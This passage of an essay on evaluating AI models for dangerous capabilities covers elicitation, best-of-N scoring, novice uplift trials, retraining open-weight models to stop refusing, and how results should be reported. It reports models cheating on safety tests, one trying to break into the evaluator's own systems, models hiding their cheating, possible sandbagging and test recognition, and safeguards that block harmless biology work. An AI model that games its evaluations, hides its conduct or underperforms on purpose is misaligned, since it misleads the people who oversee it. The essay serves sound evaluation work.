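However, counting only a model's best answer can exaggerate what a user would get. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and a patient wouldn't know which to believe. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points if the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 if they didn't. Someone who needs the model's help with a question usually can't provide that feedback.

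For hacking, counting the best attempt is much fairer, because an attacker can run the code and keep whatever works. So an evaluator should ask whether the person they are worried about could tell when an attempt had succeeded.

### Better tools for the same models

A model with plenty of tokens may still fail because it lacks tools or has no room to reason. Google's security research team, Project Zero, provided an early example in 2024 with Project Naptime.

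In Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test, a model had to read a program's source code and supply an input that exploited a flaw in it. The model had to reply in a fixed format, without writing out its reasoning or trying out its answer. All models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence in their present state.

Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought this was unrealistically hard, because human researchers work by forming a guess, testing it and trying again. They gave the models space to reason, a tool for browsing the code, a debugger and the ability to run Python. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and a program checked whether the attempt had succeeded. The table shows scores out of 1 on one of Meta's two relevant groups of tasks.

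| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | With tools, 1 try | With tools, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the new score was 20 times as high. Giving the model extra tries with the old prompt explains little of the increase. Even after 20 extra tries, the model had only partly solved some of the tasks, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score from this approach to level off at around 0.50.

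The tools helped only the models that could use them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well after 20 tries with tools as without them. Gemini 1.5 Flash seems to have been held back by the instructions, which left out that the model had to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence to explain this raised its score after 20 tries from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

On the second group of tasks, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but this overstated the effect of the tools. Some of the programs contained an accidental shortcut that made them easy to crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.58. With Meta's prompt, 20 tries and a better way of detecting crashes, both models scored 0.32 on the repaired tasks. In a fair comparison, then, the tools and the room to reason added about 0.25, half of what the original figures suggest.

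These models are long obsolete, and Glazunov and Brand did not think the models were close to replacing security researchers. The tasks always contained a security flaw, while real researchers spend much of their time working out where to look. But the models had not changed between Meta's test and theirs, so an evaluator who relied on Meta's test would have missed most of an ability that already existed.

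### What novices get from a model

When a trial uses human participants, their skill also limits the result. RAND, a research organization, ran such a trial to test whether the chatbots available in August 2025 helped people hack. Participants had eight hours, and some had a background in cybersecurity. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

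RAND's researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running it had no real knowledge of hacking. They gave it simple instructions and did little else beyond dealing with stuck processes.

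The models were newer and had better tools than the chatbots, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the human user. But the later set-up needed only someone who could install the agent, so a reassuring finding about novices can quickly stop being reassuring.

The biology trials allow a similar comparison. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult computer-based biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of 2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

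Access to models raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices who had models to help them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while the novices scored 25%. On another biology test, the figures were 61% and 42%. Using the novices' scores to measure the models would therefore have greatly underestimated what the models could do on these tests.

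On a test about human pathogens, though, assisted novices scored about the same as the average model. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 28%, ahead of the best model's 21%. The researchers suggest that people and models working together may have an advantage on such questions. But the novices could use the internet, and a few found some of the questions there in full. The researchers therefore stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early, so the result is weak evidence of such an advantage.

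Refusals probably don't explain why novices did worse than models alone. About 90% of the novices with access to models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Many checked the models' answers and were unsure which model to believe when the models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues think novices sometimes didn't rely on a model when it was right.

Assisted novices also outscored human experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no access to models, so this doesn't show that a novice with a model has an expert's general skill.

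### From the computer to the laboratory

Answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, with 153 novices randomly assigned to two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks.

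Four of the 77 people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people had succeeded with models and five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant (p ≈ 0.14).

The researchers therefore also combined the results from all five tasks, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are compatible with models somewhat lowering the chance of success or more than doubling it, though an increase is more likely. People with models also got further through the tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

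A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Lower estimates seem right for novices using the models of 2025. But the co-author also points out that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with the user's skill at drawing on it. For example, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong.

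However, better use of the models might not have been enough. RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio reviewed the participants' conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so some of the failures came from the models and not only from the novices' lack of practical skill. The analysis also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates how much current models would help, even if users are no more skilled.

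Models working alone are already strong at some tasks that link computer work to the laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that need both biology and software skills, and leading models match or exceed human experts. In one experiment, the model o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully carried out a standard procedure. Someone with a suitable robot might therefore not need to do the procedure by hand, though the experiment doesn't show that a novice could do it that way.

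The trials therefore estimate only what people without training got from particular models within a fixed time, not how dangerous a model is. A trained biologist could ask better questions and notice more of the wrong answers, and would need less help with the practical work. METR's post says that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, and that it is still unclear whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

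Good trials are also slow and expensive. The laboratory study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while the participants were working. Companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it, so they are tempted to run smaller tests.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one of these smaller trials. A few novices planned a hypothetical biological project on paper, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. Because the sample was small and one participant's result was very different from the rest, Reflection said it could conclude only that neither model offers novices material help.

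That conclusion doesn't follow, because a small sample and an outlier only make the trial inconclusive. If Beam and Kimi K3 gave similar results, both might have helped a little or both might have helped a lot. Reflection does say that the exercise didn't test laboratory skill and couldn't show whether the plans would work. It also says that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

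### Training a model to be dangerous

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so tests of the released version may miss what it could do after more training. In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make a dangerous version of it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

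The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained it to do as well as possible at biology, where it had access to the web, and at hacking. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which were probably better than what most attackers had at the time.

On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than human experts. Across the biology tests, the retrained version did better partly because it no longer refused and partly because it was more capable.

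The model remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even after the researchers trained it specifically for this. Having the model answer each question several times and choosing its most common answer made no difference on the two biology tests where they tried it. This fits AISI's suggestion that additional computing helps less when a model can't check its work, although repeated answering is only one way to use additional computing.

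Overall, the retrained model did slightly worse than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity.

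OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models. But the researchers acknowledge that they underestimated what the existing models could do, because they had not retrained those models or given them all the same tools. This error was on the safe side for the decision about gpt-oss, since it made the new model look more dangerous by comparison, but it also means the existing models' scores understate how dangerous they were.

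This is much stronger evidence about a worst case than a test of a model that refuses, but it still depends on the training methods and data OpenAI had in 2025. People who downloaded the model can keep trying with better methods and data, and OpenAI can't take their copies back.

### Scores that are too high

More generous tests can also produce false successes, either through an accidental shortcut, as in CyberSecEval 2, or because a model deliberately breaks the rules of the test.

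AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules. Without being prompted to cheat, models in its hacking tests searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers outside the task, and probed the testing software for the answer.

AISI used another model to look for cheating in the records of its tests. All five models it examined had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

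These percentages include failed attempts to cheat. They are probably too low, because the monitoring model can miss some attempts. AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in the scores they have reported. Cheating is therefore unlikely to explain the gains AISI found with larger budgets.

An evaluator who doesn't check for cheating could get an inflated score. Suppose a model honestly passes 40 of 100 runs and tries to cheat in 12 of the others. Its score rises from 40% to 46% if half of those attempts work, and to 52% if they all do. This increase is smaller than the largest effects of budgets and tools, but it could still push a model over a threshold that a developer uses to decide on safeguards.

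CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, searched its old test records and found models that had passed coding and hacking tests by cheating. Some had found the answers to hacking challenges online. According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If evaluators excuse failures caused by the test, as METR's guidelines allow, they therefore need to look just as hard for successes caused by it.

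A cheating attempt can be evidence of a dangerous ability. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a set-up mistake. The model working on it wrote code and ran it on an outside service, trying to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. A pass or a fail would not have shown whether the model had the skill the task was meant to test, but an evaluator would want to know what the model had tried.

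Asking the models about their cheating is not a reliable check. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. People still have to read the transcripts, and a run of 50 million tokens can give them 20 times as much to read as a run of 2.5 million.

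## Can failed attempts show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Failed attempts can support a limited claim, such as that people with ordinary tools and $10,000 to spend are unlikely to get working attack code out of a model this year. They can't show that nobody ever will. Even the limited claim takes more than a low score. The evaluator also needs reasons to believe that:

- the test tasks stand for the real threat,
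- the elicitation was about as good as a real attacker could manage,
- the failures were not artifact failures, and
- the model was trying.

If these four are independent, an evaluator who is 90% sure of each can be only 66% sure of all of them. If one is false, the test results are no longer good evidence that the model lacks the ability, although it may still lack it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to make a similar argument before keeping its lighter safeguards on a notably more capable model. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach certain thresholds, such as significantly helping someone with a science degree make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic has since replaced this version, but its requirements are still a useful guide to the evidence such an argument needs.

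### Evidence for the four premises

Legal, ethical and cost constraints usually prevent evaluators from testing the harm itself, as METR points out in its example protocol for testing whether AI systems could do serious harm on their own. Evaluators therefore test individual steps of an attack. A failure is most reassuring when every attacker needs that step and can't get it done some other way. For example, a model's inability to write a convincing phishing email does little to stop criminals who can write their own.

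A failed attempt is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the test is easier than the real task. A model that fails to break into an undefended test network will probably fail against a well-defended company too. Failing against the well-defended company is weaker evidence, because the model might still succeed against the many real targets with poor defences.

Anthropic's policy required a compelling case that the company had considered the most likely and most serious threats and had not omitted any that carried substantial risk. METR acknowledges that its own protocol would not catch a model that helps people engineer a pandemic by advising them. A low score on METR's tasks is therefore not evidence that a model can't give such help.

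To judge whether elicitation was good enough, METR asks whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the model's performance. AISI's results with larger token budgets show how easy such improvements can be. The best evidence that elicitation was good enough is that a second team has tried to improve performance and gained little. A plateau in the first team's score is weaker evidence, because that team may have run out of ideas.

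Anthropic's policy required its researchers to assume that attackers might get past a model's safeguards or steal the model. The researchers therefore had to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. At a minimum, they had to train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to allow for better methods that a moderately well-funded group might use in the months after the test.

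Evaluators can look for artifact failures by sorting and repairing failed runs, as METR suggests. They should also check their copy of the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that compression or software bugs can make a provider's copy perform worse than the original. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

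It is harder to tell whether the model tried. Refusals and low reasoning settings are usually easy to spot, but a model might also underperform on purpose, and its score would then not measure its ability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, 2025) tested ways of recovering abilities that researchers had hidden in models. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on a coding task. A claim that a model lacks an ability is therefore stronger if the model still fails after evaluators have trained it on similar tasks.

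Outside evaluators often lack the access to do this. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the company had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information. Developers can't be certain either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its assessment that Anthropic's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

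### What 100 failures leave open

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of attempts. It is too unreliable to do the job unattended, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

Now suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts and they all fail. A model with a 3% success rate would produce a run like that just under 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the evaluator therefore can't rule out success rates of up to about 3%. In general, the highest rate p that N failures leave open satisfies

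(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

which makes p roughly 3/N when N is large. At that rate, an attacker who also makes N attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who tries only as often as the attacker will has therefore ruled out very little.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still open | Chance at that rate that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
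| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, the evaluator needs about 2,840 failed attempts in a row, or about 28 for each attempt the attacker will make.

METR's example protocol applies the same reasoning to a model's overall score. If the range of plausible scores includes a danger threshold, the evaluator either reruns all the tasks until the whole range is below the threshold or treats the model as above it. Rerunning the tasks and stopping at the first good result makes the model more likely to pass by luck, so the protocol calls for a statistical correction.

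These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average of 2% over 50 tasks could also mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 49. Repeating an attempt would then make no difference, and the model would help an attacker only if they needed the one task it can solve. The evaluator can tell these situations apart only by having the model attempt each task many times.

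### When more attempts help an attacker

More attempts help an attacker who can tell when one has worked and can tolerate the failures. Both conditions often hold for attack code, because the attacker can run it to see whether it works and loses little if it doesn't.

Extra attempts help an attacker very little if they can't check which answers are good. If 100 attempts produce two good answers and 98 bad ones that look just as convincing, an attacker who has to pick one has a 2% chance of picking a good one, no better than with a single attempt.

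An attacker needs far fewer attempts if they can check each step before starting the next. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model gets each one right 2% of the time. An attacker who can check every step will need about 500 attempts at individual steps on average (10 × 50). If the attacker can check only the final result, each attempt at the whole attack has about a one in 10¹⁷ chance of succeeding (0.02¹⁰).

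A failed attempt can also end the attack by alerting the victim. If each failure has a 5% chance of doing so, an attacker with a 2% success rate per attempt has only a 29% chance of ever getting in. In laboratory work, a failed attempt may use weeks and materials. Succeeding takes 50 attempts on average at a 2% success rate, which would be nearly two years of work if each attempt took two weeks.

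A 2% success rate is therefore much more worrying in a model that writes attack code than in one that gives advice on a slow procedure. For the advice, the average quality of the answers may be a better guide to the risk than the quality of the best answer in 100.

### METR's doubts about o1

In 2024 METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, on tasks involving autonomous work and AI research. The models did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

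METR had about ten days with the models, and it had several reasons to doubt that their failures showed a lack of capability. The models seemed good at reasoning and planning, and a little work on the software that let them act as agents had raised their scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures also looked fixable. METR classified about 70% of the failures as spurious, using a broad definition, and roughly half of such failures in earlier models had needed only a little work to fix.

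If a model failed 60 of 100 tasks and the same proportions applied, a little more work would turn about 21 of the failures into successes (60 × 0.7 × 0.5) and raise the score from 40% to 61%. METR was therefore right not to present the original scores as an upper limit on what the models could do. The episode also suggests that if evaluators need weeks to learn how to test a new kind of model, warnings based on those tests may come after its release.

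When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about a year later, it was more willing to try to put an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months. It based this bound partly on the fairly steady trend in earlier results. It treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds because agents had rarely done as well in real work as on benchmarks.

This approach is reasonable as long as new models follow the old pattern. Extending it to hacking without further evidence would be risky, because tests with small token budgets can miss much of a model's hacking ability.

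### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

The AI Security Institute tries to make elicitation depend less on the habits of whoever does it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which the institute published in July 2025, says that methods were often inconsistent and that lessons from one model or task often didn't carry over to others. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

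Researchers following the protocol first measure a baseline so they can tell whether a change has helped. They choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They then look for glaring failures and fix them, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step. They can also choose the best of several answers or have copies of the model criticize each other.

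Under the protocol, researchers should report both what worked and what didn't, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. Claims that a model lacks a capability also depend on these negative results. If 40 prompts, three agent designs and further training all failed to improve the model's score, that is much better evidence of inability than a low score from one untuned run.

AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. An evaluator might find good evidence that a model is no use to an amateur with a laptop, but not know what a team of specialists could do with it. Reporting those two conclusions separately is better than combining them into a single verdict.

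Researchers can follow the checklist and still miss the best method. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and expects the guidance on the more intuitive parts to change.

Evaluators also have to avoid tuning a model to the test. As a rule of thumb for automated tests, the International Network suggests using two to five tasks to explore, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. Evaluators with many tasks can use a smaller share for tuning.

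Using some tasks for tuning leaves less evidence for a claim that the model lacks a capability. Suppose an evaluator tunes on 75 of 100 tasks and saves 25 for the final test. If the model fails one attempt at each of the 25, its average success rate could still be as high as 11%. More attempts at the same 25 tasks would narrow that range for those tasks, but wouldn't show how the model would do on others.

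### When a company can't rule the ability out

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It would then strengthen the safeguards and check whether the model was also approaching the next threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that it might do this for a long time with models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold.

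A company can also leave a safety margin, by acting well before a model's score reaches the level it considers dangerous. METR's example protocol shows how quickly better elicitation can use up a margin. It sorts tasks into levels, with each level's tasks taking a person about four times as long as the previous level's. The evaluator adds up the model's success rates on all the levels to get a total L, and converts it into a time in hours:

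H = 4ᴸ / 60

METR suggested that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. A model that scored 45 minutes would pass that line if better prompts raised its success rate by seven percentage points on each of three levels. METR intended the line to be very conservative, so crossing it would not have meant that a model was dangerous. The best models now score far above it.

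Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, and for evaluators to use 1% of compute on elicitation. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024 because it thought the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. At the same time, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

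After that, Anthropic tested models thoroughly whenever six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated, or when a model's performance on relevant tests had risen as much as it would with four times the training compute. Its researchers also informally forecast how scores might rise before the next round of testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has no detailed rules for elicitation. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it presents its evidence, says whether it thinks its models have crossed a threshold, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The chief executive and a designated risk officer make the final decision. The policy still recommends that developers of dangerous models make a "strong argument" for safety, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard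 regardless of what its competitors do.

One reason for the change was that it is hard to prove a model lacks a capability. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

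The uncertainty has continued with newer models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-funded attackers without safeguards. In September the company reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and kept the safeguards.

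Anthropic now releases each of these models in two forms. Fable 5.2 is for anyone, and Mythos 5.2 is for approved organizations. According to Anthropic, they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The argument for releasing Fable to the public depends much more on whether attackers can get past those safeguards than on what the model can't do.

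A company can sometimes take a precaution without settling whether a model has a dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of one of its junior researchers, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed that capability threshold.

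OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, according to Anthropic. OpenAI, for example, tested gpt-oss without its refusals by making a deliberately dangerous version of the model.

### Too little caution and too much

Bowman argues that understating a system's abilities can make it harder to stop the harm it causes. If researchers tell a company that its working system doesn't understand language, the company may ignore their accurate warning that the system is biased.

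Bowman also found that research on weaknesses is often out of date when it appears. In a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference, the median gap between a model's release and the study of its weaknesses was nearly three years. Developers try to keep a model's successes and fix its failures in the next model, so evidence of a failure goes out of date sooner than evidence of a success.

Bowman was writing about academic research on language, and he considers exaggerated claims of ability harmful too. But his argument applies at least as well to tests for dangerous capabilities, where false reassurance could do far more harm. A claim that a model can't do something should at least come with a date for retesting.

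However, an evaluator can't treat every unexplained failure as hidden ability. Almost every evaluation leaves some failures unexplained, so no model would pass under that rule. The company would make the same decision whatever the results, and would have little reason to run the tests.

Precautions can also block harmless work by ordinary users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its cautious safeguards would catch some harmless requests but would be triggered in under 5% of sessions. Safeguards that are rarely triggered overall can still affect much of a biologist's work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for good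 or harm.

In its example protocol, METR says that a developer whose model crosses a cautious threshold should often pause and run better tests before paying for expensive protections against a danger that may not exist. It also warns that a company under pressure might design the new tests to get the answer it wants, so METR recommends that independent experts examine them.

An evaluator can also estimate how far unexplained failures understate a model's ability. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks and fails the other 60 for unknown reasons. The evaluator picks 20 of the failed tasks at random, works hard to get the model to pass each one, and succeeds with five. If the same share of the remaining failures could be fixed, the model would pass about 55 tasks in total. With a sample of 20, that estimate could easily be off by five or ten points, and better methods might fix more failures.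 But it is still more useful than a score of 40, which would be correct only if the model were unable to do any of the tasks it failed, or a score of 100, which would be correct only if it could do all of them.

### One evaluation, two reports

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI agent that companies use to find flaws in their own software. The evaluator gives the agent 20 short tasks and 20 long ones, and in each it has to find and exploit a flaw in a test system.

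The evaluator first runs the agent as sold, ten times on each task. It succeeds in 54 of 200 attempts at the short tasks (27%) and 6 of 200 attempts at the long ones (3%), or 15% overall. Using a separate set of practice tasks, the evaluator then removes the refusals, repairs a faulty tool and raises the token budget tenfold. With these changes, the agent solves 24 of the original 40 tasks at least once in ten attempts and fails all ten attempts at each of the other 16.

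For a reliability report, the evaluator needs to know what customers ask for. If 90% of their requests resemble the short tasks and 10% resemble the long ones, the product will succeed about 25% of the time (0.9 × 27% + 0.1 × 3%), so its failure rate is about 75%, not the 85% calculated from the raw total. Failures caused by refusals and the faulty tool all count as failures in this report.

The agent can solve at least the 24 tasks it solved in testing, but its failures on the other 16 don't show that it can't solve them. Ten failed attempts at a task are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so an attacker willing to make 100 attempts might solve several of the 16.

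The International Network recommends using averages to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. It also asks evaluators to state how they combined the results of repeated attempts and whether the safeguards were on. The table lists what each report should include.

| | Reliability report | Capability report |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The product customers get, with its usual safeguards and limits | A version without refusals, with the tools and budget a realistic attacker could afford |
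| Tasks | How the evaluator chose them, and how often each kind occurs in use | Which steps of which threats they represent, and which threats they leave out |
| Main result | The failure rate, weighted by the usage distribution, with its margin of error | What the model achieved at least once, and in how many attempts |
| Refusals and faults in the set-up | Included if customers would meet them | Repaired and rerun, with the number of failures still unexplained |
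| Repeated attempts | How much the results vary from one run to the next | What each attempt costs, and whether an attacker could tell which one had worked |
| What the test could have missed | The highest rate still open for serious failures it did not find | The highest success rate still open for each unsolved task |
| Elicitation | Only the settings and instructions that customers use | Everything the evaluators tried, including what didn't help |
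| When to test again | When the product changes or customers start asking for different things | By a set date, or sooner if better tools or training methods appear |

A company considering buying this agent should expect about three out of four requests to fail. Someone deciding what safeguards the agent needs should assume that an attacker can use it to solve at least 24 of the 40 tasks, and that ten attempts at each of the other 16 were too few to show that it can't solve them.
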